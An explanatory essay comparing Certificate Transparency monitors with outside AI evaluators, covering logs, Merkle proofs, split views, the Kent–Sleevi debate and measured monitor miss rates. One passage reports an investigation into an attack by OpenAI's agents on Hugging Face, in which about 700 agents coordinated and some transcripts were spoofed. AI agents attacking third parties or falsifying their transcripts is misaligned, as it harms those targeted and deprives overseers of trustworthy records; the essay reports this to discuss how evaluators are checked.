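# Who checks the checkers: Certificate Transparency monitors and third-party AI evaluators

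## Certificates, public logs, monitors and AI evaluators

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Engineers at Google developed it in 2013 so that outside people and services, called monitors, could spot certificates that should never have been issued. Nobody is assigned to check the monitors, on the assumption that if one misses a false certificate, another will find it. The public faces a similar problem in artificial intelligence, where it must decide how far to rely on evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models and examine developers' safety claims.

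### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to gmail.com, it needs evidence that the server belongs to Google. The server sends a certificate, a short signed file that binds the name gmail.com to a public key. Only the site's operator should hold the matching private key. The signature comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates. If the signature is valid and the server can show that it holds the private key, the browser opens an encrypted connection.

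Any CA that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any website. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that runs both logs and a monitor, likens this to a castle with 150 doors. The original design dates from the 1990s. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) lists its assumptions, including that CAs would not issue certificates fraudulently and that browsers would honour the cancellation of a bad one. There was no public list of issued certificates, so a site's owner had no regular way to learn that another CA had issued one in the site's name.

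MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ*, written for a computer science course, describes how an attacker can use a false certificate. The attacker, on the same wireless network as the victim, waits for the browser to look up the address of gmail.com and answers with the address of a different server. That server presents the false certificate. Because a real CA signed it, the browser raises no warning, and the victim types a password into a copy of the login page. The attacker can then log in to the real account and relay the real inbox to the victim, so that nothing looks wrong.

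In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, forged a certificate covering google.com addresses and used it to impersonate Gmail to targeted users in Iran. Google caught the forgery through certificate pinning, in which the browser already carries a record of the keys a particular site uses. Cloudflare notes that pinning does not scale well to the whole web, and the owner of a less prominent site would probably not have found out about a forgery. Google's engineers' solution was to make the certificates themselves public. CAs and others have since logged more than 17 billion of them.

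### One certificate from request to alert

To get a certificate for example.org, the site's owner generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to a CA. The CA checks that the applicant controls the name, for instance by asking the applicant to put a random value in the site's address records. A log is a public, append-only list of certificates whose operator signs commitments to its contents. As Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains, the finished certificate has to carry evidence of logging, but a log can give that evidence only for something it has already received. So the CA first makes a precertificate, which has the same contents plus a marker that causes browsers to reject it, and submits this to several logs.

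Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the site's owner. Each log adds the entry to a structure called a Merkle tree and signs a summary of the whole tree, called the signed tree head.

Logs of the original design issue an SCT, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log, before they add it, and operators have sometimes failed to add it in time. Cloudflare says its own logs have had prolonged outages, most recently in November 2023, when a data centre lost power. Logs of a newer design hold the CA's request for a few seconds and return the SCT only once the entry is in the tree. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that also runs logs, decided to move entirely to the newer design. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate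 Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) set 28 February 2026 as the date for shutting down its old logs.

A visitor's browser now receives the certificate and checks the signature on each SCT. Chrome and Safari both require at least two SCTs. The browser can check them without contacting a log, which protects the user's privacy. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) points out that a browser that asked the log for further proof would disclose which site its user was visiting. The SCTs show that log operators have committed to publishing the certificate, but not that the certificate is genuine, which no log checks.

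Laurie and colleagues specify a procedure in which a monitor fetches the latest signed tree head, verifies the signature, downloads every new entry, picks out the names it watches and confirms that the entries produce the tree the operator signed. The monitor also needs information from outside the log to recognize a false certificate, such as a list of the certificates the domain owner ordered or the CAs the owner uses. Some large companies run monitors for their own names, while other owners subscribe to a service that alerts them when a certificate for their name appears. A person then has to investigate the alert. MIT expects most alerts to be harmless, as when somebody has legitimately obtained a new certificate for the site. If the certificate is false, the owner can press the CA to revoke it, and in a serious case browser makers may stop trusting the CA.

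Monitors can detect a false certificate only after it has been issued. A log may take the full permitted delay to add an entry, and may serve a tree head as old as that delay, so a certificate can go unseen for up to twice the delay. If the permitted delay is 24 hours, an attacker could use a false certificate for two days before any monitor could see it, even if the log followed every rule.

### Two proofs from a four-entry tree

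A Merkle tree lets a reader check one certificate in a log of billions of entries, or check that the operator has removed nothing, without downloading the whole log. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string.

If a log holds certificates 1 to 4, hashing each one gives h1, h2, h3 and h4. Hashing these in pairs gives h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4). Hashing those two together gives the root, R4 = H(h12, h34), which the operator signs.

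```
          R4
        /    \
     h12      h34
     /  \     /  \
   h1   h2  h3   h4
```

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. For certificate 3, the log supplies two hashes, h4 and h12. The reader hashes certificate 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If that root equals the signed R4, certificate 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion entries needs about thirty hashes.

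A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log held only the first three certificates an hour ago. The third hash had no pair, so it moved up unchanged and the root was R3 = H(h12, h3). The log now supplies h12, h3 and h4. The reader rebuilds R3 from h12 and h3 and compares it with the old signed tree head, then computes H(h12, H(h3, h4)) and compares that with R4. Both roots depend on the same h12 and h3. If the operator had replaced certificate 2 in the past hour, h12 would have changed, and no choice of hashes would have satisfied both comparisons. This stops a corrupt operator from logging a false certificate during an attack and deleting it afterwards.

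### Split views and witnesses

The two proofs tie a tree head to the certificates beneath it and to earlier heads that the same reader has seen, but not to what other readers see. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one with a forged gmail.com certificate to show the victim and one without it to show Google's monitor, and every proof would verify for both. Laurie and colleagues concede that because of this problem, called a split view, browsers and monitors have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

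The trick is awkward to sustain. According to MIT's FAQ, the operator would have to keep the victim on a separate tree permanently and add every genuine certificate the victim might encounter, because the trees could never merge again without failing a consistency proof. Because SCTs are required from more than one log, a CA colluding with a single operator would also have to obtain an SCT for its false certificate from another operator.

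Readers can detect a split view by comparing their signed tree heads. If two tree heads cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the readers have proof of misconduct signed by the operator. If the numbers differ, they can demand a consistency proof, which a log showing a split view will be unable to produce. Engineers call this exchange of tree heads gossip. Laurie and colleagues mention it as an area of research but do not define it.

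A witness compares a log's tree heads on other people's behalf. It remembers the last tree head it signed, asks for a consistency proof when a new one arrives, and signs the new one only if the proof holds. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one honest witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but ruling out a split view takes several. Suppose readers accept a tree head only if three out of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting heads would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. Witnesses do not check what the entries contain, so a log full of forged certificates can still collect every signature it needs if it shows everyone the same forgeries.

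Much of the early witnessing took place outside CT, on software logs such as Go's checksum database, which holds fingerprints of packages for the Go programming language. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes how outside parties would detect any change to an existing entry there. Transparency.dev counts 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians, though a single Google team is behind that network. Other witness services were mostly trials in 2026. That spring, Google was offering witnesses for development and staging and still preparing its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users of "decent odds of encountering bugs". Browsers accept today's certificates based on their SCTs and don't require a witness's signature.

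That is due to change with Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format that the IETF, the internet's main standards body, is drafting. Such a certificate cannot exist outside a log's tree. Chrome plans to require two signatures on a standalone certificate, one from the issuing CA and one from a separately managed mirror, though *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, 2026) calls these plans provisional. A mirror keeps a full copy of the log and signs its tree heads, so if a CA presented a split view, monitors could read each accepted version from the mirrors that had signed it. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple's rules require three such signatures. Chrome has scheduled the full launch of this phase for early 2027, and the ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, aims to be in production the same year. At the end of 2026,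 ordinary browsing therefore still depends on log operators not colluding with CAs, and on such collusion being hard to get away with.

### Three meanings of "auditor"

"Auditor" means quite different things in the literature on CT and on AI. A log auditor is software that uses inclusion and consistency proofs to check whether a log is operating as promised. MIT's FAQ places it in the browser, although a monitor can do the same checks. A log auditor does not look for false certificates, so it would pass DigiNotar's forgery if the log had recorded it properly.

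A CA auditor is an accounting or certification firm that a CA pays to inspect its procedures, including how it handles keys and checks certificate applicants. Browser makers rely on the results. For example, the Chrome Root Program, which decides which CAs Chrome will trust, has asked CAs applying to it for their audit history. A monitor examines the certificates a CA issues rather than the organisation itself.

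In AI, an auditor is usually an outside body that examines a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how such work should develop, defines it as third parties using deep and secure access to non-public information to rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. "Evaluator" is less confusing than "auditor" and also covers organisations that only test models.

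### What an AI evaluator does

An evaluator typically starts with a worry, for instance that a model could help someone break into computer networks or might deceive its users. They turn the worry into tasks, run the model on them, often with tools and many attempts, and read the transcripts to see how it succeeded or failed. Some of the work concerns the company more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine a developer's internal-only AI systems, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

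An evaluator delivers a report that describes the tests, gives the results, and assesses what they mean for the risk in question. Investigations after an incident end in a similar report. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over six days, the investigators found that about 700 of about 1,200 agents had taken part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that transcripts, which such investigations depend on, had been spoofed in about 7% of cases.

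When a site owner hears nothing from a monitor, or a reader finds nothing alarming in an evaluator's report, neither can easily tell whether the search was careful. Laurie and colleagues write that an SCT does not guarantee protection, because the appropriate monitors might not have checked the logs. CT lets anyone become a monitor and relies on enough people doing so. AI evaluators are fewer and generally need the developer's permission to examine a system. In both fields, it is unclear whether having many checkers is enough if nobody checks them.

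## Why Certificate Transparency leaves its monitors unchecked

As Sun, Lin and colleagues explain in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), CAs and logs are inspected by others because they are central parties that a bug or an attack could make faulty. Certificate Transparency has no such inspection for log auditors, browsers, domain owners and monitors, and relies on their number or self-interest to keep them honest.

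Self-interest gives most of these unchecked parties a reason to be careful. A browser that skipped the check on SCTs would endanger its own users, and a domain owner who reads the logs carelessly suffers from any false certificate it overlooks. Self-interest is a weaker check on a monitor that an owner hires, because the monitor's operator is not the victim of the attack and may never hear of it. The remaining safeguard is redundancy, the expectation that if one monitor misses a false certificate, another will find it.

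According to Sun and colleagues, the original design assumed that domain owners would monitor their own names, but ordinary owners mostly use third parties. Monitoring takes substantial resources. The logs grew by about 6 million records a day in 2018 and 15 million a day in 2022. Some records are malformed, and a monitor also has to keep up with a changing list of logs.

In 2013, the prediction on the CT website was instead that CAs would run most monitors. On the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, one participant asked what a CA could learn from the logs that was not already in its own database. Hill (2013) replied in *Question on CT* that a CA might find certificates under its own root with serial numbers it did not know, as in the DigiNotar case. In the same thread, Rick Andrews of Symantec pointed out that the specification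 did not explain how a monitor would find all the logs it had to read.

CT could have included inspectors for monitors, but somebody would then have had to inspect the inspectors. Sun and colleagues propose such a role, the watcher, which compares the answers of several monitors. They accept that a watcher might be faulty, or might find a fault and not report it, and they rely on there being enough watchers for at least one to report it. Since this design still depends on redundancy, it is arguably simpler to add another monitor. A monitor can also do less harm than a CA or a log. Browsers never consult monitors, so a corrupt monitor can fail to report a false certificate but cannot make a browser accept it.

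### Chrome's checks on logs

Logs face much stricter checks than monitors. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator files a public application and declares itself organisationally independent of every existing operator. Before Chrome includes the log, Google checks, partly at random, that it follows its specification, is available often enough, and is append-only and consistent "from every point of view". Google also asks operators to accept certificates from its own Merge Delay Monitor Root, so that Google can submit entries and time how long the log takes to add them.

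The testing continues for as long as the log runs. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, sums up the policy as 99% availability, 100% correctness and "101% communication". Chrome enforces it with a tool called Monologue, which checks that a log responds, that certificates appear in it and that its successive trees are consistent. Chrome calls Monologue a compliance monitor, but it does a log auditor's job. Chrome publishes the availability figures daily. Its security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. They investigate whether the log or their own checks caused the problem, discuss it on a public mailing list and, if necessary, retire the log. Chrome reserves the right to remove any log at any time for any reason.

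Chrome used to calculate a log's uptime only from requests for its latest signed tree head, according to *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2023). A log could therefore have scored well while failing to serve the entries that monitors need to read. Chrome found this weakness itself and extended its measurements to other kinds of request.

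CT monitors face no application process or uptime requirement, and nobody submits a test certificate to find out whether they raise an alarm. The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software Trillian, helps explain why such checks would be harder for monitors than for logs. In this model, a claimant signs a statement, a believer acts on it, a verifier can tell whether it is true, and an arbiter acts against claimants whose statements prove false. For a certificate, the claimant is the CA, the believer is the browser, the verifier is the domain owner, and the arbiter is the browser maker. A log's promise to publish an entry fits the same pattern, since the operator signs it, anyone who holds it can check it after the deadline, and the browser maker can drop the log.

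A monitor that sends no alert implies that no suspicious certificate has appeared for the owner's domain name. The owner believes this and does nothing. But the monitor has signed no statement that the owner could later use as evidence against it, and no arbiter can remove it from a list.

Researchers have proposed ways to supply the missing evidence. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) describes monitoring services as trusted third parties and proposes a CT extension that would let owners verify that their notifications are correct. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers an owner who discovers a false certificate in use after a hired monitor raised no alarm. In the CT variant it analyses, receipts make it possible to test whether the monitor is to blame. An owner could use the same test for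 spot checks, or have several monitors check one another.

### Kent's threat analysis and Sleevi's objections

Engineers revising CT at the IETF knew that monitors went unchecked. Kent, Mandelberg and Seo (2016) tried to specify the monitor's job in a draft, *Certificate Transparency (CT) Requirements for Monitors and Auditors*. A customer would give the monitor a list of names and the correct public key for each. The monitor would read every new log entry, and if a name matched but the key did not, it would treat the certificate as false and send the owner the log entry. It would also need a log auditor's reports on every log it read. They recommended that monitors publish which logs they read and which log auditors they relied on, so that customers could choose between monitors.

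None of this would have shown whether a monitor was doing its job. Kent and colleagues wrote that CT had no way to detect misbehaviour by a monitor, and that such a mechanism would help owners who relied on third parties. They called its absence a "residual vulnerability" and suggested that owners monitor for themselves or use more than one service.

The draft expired in November 2016. In *WGLC started for draft-ietf-trans-threat-analysis*, Kent later described it as "now expired, never adopted" and wrote that crt.sh, a certificate search site, was a monitor by the draft's description but not by the text of the new CT specification. Without agreement on what a monitor must do, it is hard to say when one has failed.

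Kent (2018), in *Attack and Threat Model for Certificate Transparency*, then worked through what could go wrong under the new specification. Kent's cases vary by whether the CA is malicious, whether anyone logs the certificate, and whether the log and the third-party monitor are honest. In every case where the monitor misbehaves, the owner hears nothing, even if the log is honest. Kent wrote that CT "does not include any measures to detect misbehavior by third-party monitors". The advice to owners was again to request monitoring from several sources. Kent thought many sites would find running their own monitor too burdensome and warned against assuming that every site would do so.

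Ryan Sleevi, another participant in the working group, objected to much of this. Sleevi (2018), in *Review of draft-ietf-trans-threat-analysis-15*, argued that Kent had treated monitors as arbiters of truth, when they only point out certificates worth investigating. Only the owner can decide whether a certificate is false, and even the owner may be confused, for instance when the marketing team orders a certificate that the domains team doesn't know about. But Sleevi conceded that an "Evil Monitor" could suppress notices.

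A second objection was that Kent had left out browser makers. They use the logs to supervise CAs, so every site benefits when they find a mistake, even if its owner has not hired a monitor. Sleevi also disliked sorting cases by whether a CA was malicious, because outsiders cannot tell a malicious CA from an incompetent one.

In *responses to Ryan's detailed comments on draft-ietf-trans-threat-analysis-15* (2018), Kent conceded some points of wording, such as saying that monitors inform owners of "potential" mis-issuance. Kent kept the passages on misbehaving monitors and replied that an owner might rely on several monitors to improve the odds. Kent also defended leaving out a role for browser makers, arguing that the analysis covered the specification, not current practice, and that IETF documents did not define such a role. Sleevi, in the same thread, called the omission a significant oversight.

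Sleevi was right that the logs have many more readers than the monitors that owners hire, but this helps less with false certificates than with other errors. Anyone can spot a certificate whose format breaks the rules, but a well-formed certificate for example.org that the owner never ordered can look like a routine renewal to everyone else. If, as Sleevi maintained, only the owner can recognise such a certificate as false, a browser maker that reads every log cannot replace a monitor that alerts the owner. The two disagreed about the scope of the analysis and the role of monitors, but not about whether a bad monitor could leave an owner unaware of a false certificate.

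### What a bad monitor can do

The simplest failure is that a monitor doesn't report a false certificate. It may have a bug, it may not read the log that contains the certificate, or its operator may be working with the attacker. An honest monitor with a known bug can be almost as useful to an attacker as a corrupt one. Sun and colleagues describe an attack that exploits such a bug. The attacker obtains a false certificate by hijacking the victim's internet traffic, or corrupting its address records, while the CA checks who controls the name. The attacker words the certificate so that a flaw in the victim's monitor will hide it. At the time of their experiments, the search service of Entrust, a CA, was case-sensitive, so a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for the usual spelling.

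A corrupt monitor can also answer selectively. It might give most people the full list of certificates and the victim a shorter one, or give a wrong answer once and the right one afterwards. Sun and colleagues point out that accidental faults tend to repeat, so others can reproduce them, whereas malicious behaviour is erratic. Another customer who tests the monitor may therefore find nothing wrong. The victim would have to compare the answers it received with another monitor's, or with the logs.

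The third possibility is a false alarm, which Kent worried might lead a CA to revoke a valid certificate. Sleevi replied that investigating alerts is an expected and essential part of using CT, and Kent accepted that the real danger was a CA overreacting. False alarms are the least serious of these failures because the owner can look up the certificate and compare it with its own records, which it can't do if the monitor sends no alert.

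### How much redundancy helps

Suppose that each of *n* monitors misses a false certificate with probability *q*, and that their misses are independent, so that a miss by one says nothing about the others. The probability that all of them miss it is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.2, which is within the range of miss rates that researchers have measured, five monitors all miss with probability

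0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. If an attacker corrupts one of the five, the other four still all miss with a probability of only 0.0016, or one in 625. Nobody needs to know which monitor is corrupt, or even that one is. This is the case for leaving monitors unchecked at its strongest. Five mediocre monitors, one of them working for the attacker, do far better than a single monitor that an inspector has certified as missing just 1% of false certificates.

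The weak point is independence. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one fault makes several checkers miss the same thing together. Suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects all of them. That cause operates with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and when it does, every monitor misses. The rest of the time, each monitor misses independently with probability (0.2 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 0.184, which keeps its overall miss rate at 0.2. The probability that all five miss is then

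0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184⁵ ≈ 0.0202.

That is about one in 50, roughly 60 times higher than if the monitors missed independently. One corrupt monitor now raises the figure only to 0.0211. The table shows how the result depends on the number of monitors watching a name.

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | Same, with one corrupt | All miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause | Same, with one corrupt |
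|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.0016 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

When monitors' failures share a cause, the first two or three monitors provide most of the benefit. Beyond five, adding monitors of the same kind helps very little, and it makes more sense to look for the fault they share.

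Such faults could arise in several ways. Monitors might use the same software to read certificates and all mishandle the same unusual one, or they might all miss a new log. Sleevi raises the possibility that an attacker could issue a billion worthless certificates so that monitors fall behind and find the one that matters too late. Kent warns monitors not to take their list of genuine certificates from a CA's own database, because a corrupt CA could add the false certificate to it, and every monitor that used the database would then approve that certificate.

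The calculation also treats *q* as if certificates arrived at random, but an attacker chooses which certificate to issue. If the attacker knows of flaws in three of the five monitors and crafts a certificate that all three will miss, only the other two can catch it. Even if those two are independent, they both miss it with probability 0.04. An average miss rate can therefore overstate how well monitors protect against an attacker who has studied them.

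### An owner with one monitor

The *n* in these calculations is the number of monitors that would alert the owner to a false certificate, which may be far smaller than the number that exist. An owner who subscribes to one monitor and never looks elsewhere has *n* = 1. If that monitor is one of five and an attacker corrupts it, the chance that no monitor finds the certificate rises from 0.00032 to 0.0016, a minor loss for CT as a whole, but the chance that the owner hears nothing rises from 0.2 to 1. The other four monitors may well have the certificate in their databases, but the owner is not their customer, and their operators cannot know that the owner never ordered it.

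Some monitors also protect only the domain owners who search them regularly. Of the twelve third-party monitors that Sun and colleagues list, seven offered alerts by subscription, and the others only answered searches.

Subscribing to a second, independent monitor greatly reduces the owner's chance of hearing nothing, to 0.04 normally and 0.2 if an attacker has corrupted one of the two. Kent's advice to use several monitors is therefore sound, but nothing in CT makes owners follow it. Although Chrome requires more than one log, no similar rule requires a site to have a second monitor, and an owner whose only monitor reports nothing has no particular reason to want another.

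### Five conditions for relying on redundancy

Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* warns designers who copy CT that any difference in the roles, the actors or their motivations can undermine the security of the copy. Redundancy can make up for unchecked monitors only if access is open, all readers see the same record, anyone can check an alarm, several independent monitors watch each name, and there is a remedy that still works after detection.

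Open access means that anyone can become a monitor without permission from the CAs or the log operators. If CAs or log operators could choose the monitors, they could admit a few careless or friendly ones and so control both *n* and *q*. Open access also lets a newcomer read the same entries as an established monitor and expose what it missed. Chrome supports open access by requiring logs to keep their endpoints public. Reading the logs still takes a lot of resources, though, and twelve services is a small number for a system open to anyone.

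All those readers must also see the same record. If a log shows its monitors a version without the false certificate, they will all miss it however careful they are, and a hundred monitors will do no better than one. In the arithmetic, the shared cause then accounts for every miss. This is one reason for checking logs strictly while leaving monitors unchecked. Chrome's consistency tests and the comparison of tree heads described earlier protect the assumption that all monitors see the same record, on which their redundancy depends.

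The calculation also assumes that one alarm is enough, even if the other four monitors raise none. That is reasonable only if people can check whether the alarm is true. If nobody could tell a true alarm from a false one, owners might wait until at least three of the five monitors agreed. With *q* = 0.2 and independent misses, the chance of a false certificate getting through would then rise from 0.00032 to about 0.058, or one in 17. An attacker who had corrupted three monitors could prevent owners from ever acting on an alarm.

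CT avoids this because a monitor can pass on the certificate itself, which carries the CA's signature, so a report from an unknown or disreputable monitor is as good as one from Google. Outsiders can confirm that the certificate exists and which CA signed it, but they have to learn from the owner whether it was authorised. Kent expects a CA to ask for proof that the complaint comes from the right person before it revokes the certificate.

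Several monitors must watch each name, and they must be independent in the ways that matter for the attack. Monitors run by different companies are not independent enough if they share software or reference data. Chrome makes log operators declare their independence from one another, but nobody asks monitor operators to do the same. Three of the monitors on Sun and colleagues' list are run by companies that also sign certificates: Entrust, Cloudflare and DigiCert. If a domain owner buys both certificates and monitoring from the same CA, one break-in may both produce the false certificate and suppress the alarm.

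Finally, a remedy must still work after detection, because monitors find a false certificate only once it exists. If a log takes the full 24 hours it is usually allowed before publishing the entry, and the CA takes another day to revoke the certificate, the attacker has had two days to use it. CT's design rests on the assumption that stopping the attack after two days is still worth a good deal. If the damage were complete within the first hour, extra monitors could help identify the culprit and perhaps deter the next attack, but they could not protect the victim.

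Kent doubted that the remedy would work against a malicious CA. Such a CA could refuse to revoke the certificate, or revoke it publicly while telling the victim's browser that it was still good. Browser makers could reject everything the CA had issued, but this would also break the sites of its honest customers. If two parent CAs had vouched for the malicious one, a browser that blocked it through one parent might still accept it through the other. Monitors also had no standard way to tell a browser to reject a particular certificate.

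Sleevi thought this analysis missed what browser makers already did. Google, Apple and Mozilla based their handling of revocation partly on CT, and their browsers followed the companies' own revocation records, whatever the CA told an individual user. Browsers could also block a CA's key, and so reject every certificate signed with it. Sleevi seems to be right about how the web operates, although Kent's analysis seems right about the specification as written. The remedy depends on a few browser makers who can change what their users' software accepts.

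The higher the stakes, the less one can rely on such a remedy. Trillian calls CT's approach "trust but verify" because the browser acts on the certificate first and the owner checks it later. It considers this reasonable when the action is low-stakes and the claimant has a good reputation. As the possible loss grows, the believer will want more reason to trust the claimant, or more verification before acting.

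## How well the monitors have worked

Leaving monitors unchecked makes sense only if each one misses few certificates and different monitors seldom miss the same ones. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019), Li, Lin and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to check whether both are true. They chose five services that let anyone search for a site's certificates: crt.sh (run by the CA Sectigo), SSLMate's Cert Spotter, Censys, and search pages run by Google and Facebook.

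### Five monitors and 6,000 websites

On 27 October 2018, the researchers asked each monitor for all unexpired certificates of the 1,000 most visited websites. In January 2019 they did the same for 5,000 sites drawn at random from the rest of the top million.

They had no complete list to compare the answers with. They point out that nobody would need CT if such a list were easy to get. So they pooled the five answers and treated the pool as the full set. A log may hold a precertificate, the final certificate or both, so the researchers counted two entries as one certificate if they had the same issuer, serial number, start date and expiry date.

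| Monitor | Certificates missed, top 1,000 sites | Top sites with incomplete results (of 982) | Certificates missed, sites ranked 500,001 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 | 6.7% |

The high rates in the first column come largely from sites with very many certificates. A site in the top 1,000 had 389 certificates on average, while one near the bottom of the list had about eight. All five monitors found the certificate for each of the 50 top sites that had only one. The owner of a small site who used Censys, crt.sh or SSLMate therefore faced a miss rate under 1%, at least for certificates not designed to be missed. That is far below the 20% assumed in the earlier redundancy calculation.

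Li and colleagues warn that even the pooled results may be incomplete. They started with crt.sh's results for the top 1,000 sites and added the other monitors' results one at a time, and the pool kept growing. Facebook's monitor, which they added last, contributed 5,743 certificates that none of the other four had returned, so a sixth monitor would probably have added others.

They also ran a small test with 102 certificates they had obtained from Let's Encrypt for their own domains, so they knew which certificates the monitors should return. Four of the monitors returned all 102 within eight hours. Facebook's was still missing 21 about four weeks later.

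### Ayer's reply

In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked a CT mailing list whether anyone had a remedy for the missing certificates. Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate and wrote Cert Spotter, replied that there was no credible evidence of a serious problem.

Ayer had corresponded with one of the researchers in May 2019, before they published, and found several mistakes in how they tested Cert Spotter. Cert Spotter returns long results in pages, and they had read only the first. They had also queried an undocumented experimental address. Some of the "missing" certificates came from CAs that browsers do not trust and were not in any log that browsers recognise, so no browser would have accepted them. Many others were precertificates, which Cert Spotter leaves out on purpose when it can return the final certificate. According to Ayer, the researchers could not produce any certificate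 that complied with CT and was really missing.

The published paper incorporated some of this, but Ayer thought that the four-field matching was still wrong. If a CA signs a precertificate with a special signing certificate, the precertificate and the final certificate name different issuers. The researchers' method then counts them as two certificates, so a monitor that returns only the final one appears to have missed the other. Ayer also objected to how the researchers treated a few very large domains, such as amazonaws.com. Cert Spotter restricts searches of these domains because they use a lot of resources, and its error message includes instructions for requesting access. The researchers counted the results as missing and wrote that SSLMate was protecting users' privacy, a claim Ayer called "a complete fabrication".

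The 47.1% figure for SSLMate is therefore unreliable. If the matching was faulty, it may also have inflated the pool by counting some certificates twice. That would make every monitor's miss rate somewhat too high and account for part of the pool's growth. The two sides also disagree about their correspondence. The researchers wrote that SSLMate promised to investigate and then sent no further feedback, but Ayer says the explanations filled six emails and has offered to supply them.

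One of Ayer's objections is much weaker against the longer version of the study. In *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (2021), Li, Lin and colleagues found that all but seven of the 314,344 entries missed by at least one monitor came from CAs that Microsoft, Mozilla or Apple trusted. Every missing entry was also in at least one of eight Google logs that crt.sh, SSLMate and Censys all read. The cause must therefore be what those monitors did with entries after downloading them, or how the researchers queried the monitors.

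The evidence of faults in the other monitors is stronger, because some of the operators admitted them. Google's team told the researchers that a bug in its handling of precertificates, which it fixed in July 2019, had caused about 86% of its missing results. Another 10% came from mishandling underscores in domain names. Censys thought that a data migration might explain its gaps. crt.sh had left entries waiting in a queue for days, and in some cases for more than a year. The test with 102 known certificates is also still valid, since it did not depend on pooling. The study still shows that several well-known monitors lost certificates without telling anyone, though its exact rates are doubtful.

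Matt Palmer, replying to Kimura in the same thread, saw no need for a technical remedy. He argued that a customer has a claim against a monitor that breaks a contractual promise of complete results, but no legitimate complaint if the contract promises nothing. That may be right legally, but many owners use free services, and even an owner with a strong contract has to discover the failure before making a claim.

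### How a watcher compares monitors

Several of the same researchers later automated the comparison. Sun and colleagues built a watcher, a program that repeats the following steps every day for a list of domain names.

1. It sends each name to every monitor at about the same time and puts the answers into a common format.
2. It pools all the answers received so far and uses the four fields to count each certificate once. For each day, it leaves out certificates that had expired or had not yet reached a log.
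3. It counts how many monitors have returned each certificate. If only one or two have, it discards the certificate as irrelevant. It makes an exception for certificates so new, or so short-lived, that slow monitors may not have had time to process them.
4. It compares each monitor's answer with the remaining pool, called the reference set, and lists what the monitor failed to return.
5. It sorts the failures. The monitor may have been late, may have hit a limit on the number of results, or may not read any log that holds the certificate. Whatever is left is a suspected bug.

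Suppose example.org has ten certificates. Five of the six monitors return all ten, and the sixth returns nine. The certificate the sixth monitor missed has five votes, so it stays in the reference set, and the watcher records it as missing from that monitor's results.

A fuller version of the watcher trains a machine-learning model to predict which certificates a monitor will miss. The features the model relies on most suggest where to look for the bug. For Google's monitor, one of these features was the certificate's lifetime. Certificates valid for less than 91 days made up 98% of those the monitor missed but only 22.5% of the whole collection. The researchers then searched for individual missing certificates by exact name or by fingerprint, a hash that identifies one certificate. If even the fingerprint search failed, the monitor had probably never downloaded or stored the certificate.

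### What six monitors missed in 2020

Sun and colleagues ran the watcher for 52 days, from 25 January to 16 March 2020, on the five monitors from the earlier study and one run by Entrust. They picked 4,000 domains at random from the top million and dropped four that had too many certificates to search within a day. Together, the monitors returned 964,050 different certificates. Every monitor failed to return some of these at some point, with the share missed ranging from 8.4% to 65.7% depending on the monitor. The researchers also identified 14 design or implementation problems.

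"At some point" covers very different failures, since a certificate counts as missed if the monitor left it out on a single day.

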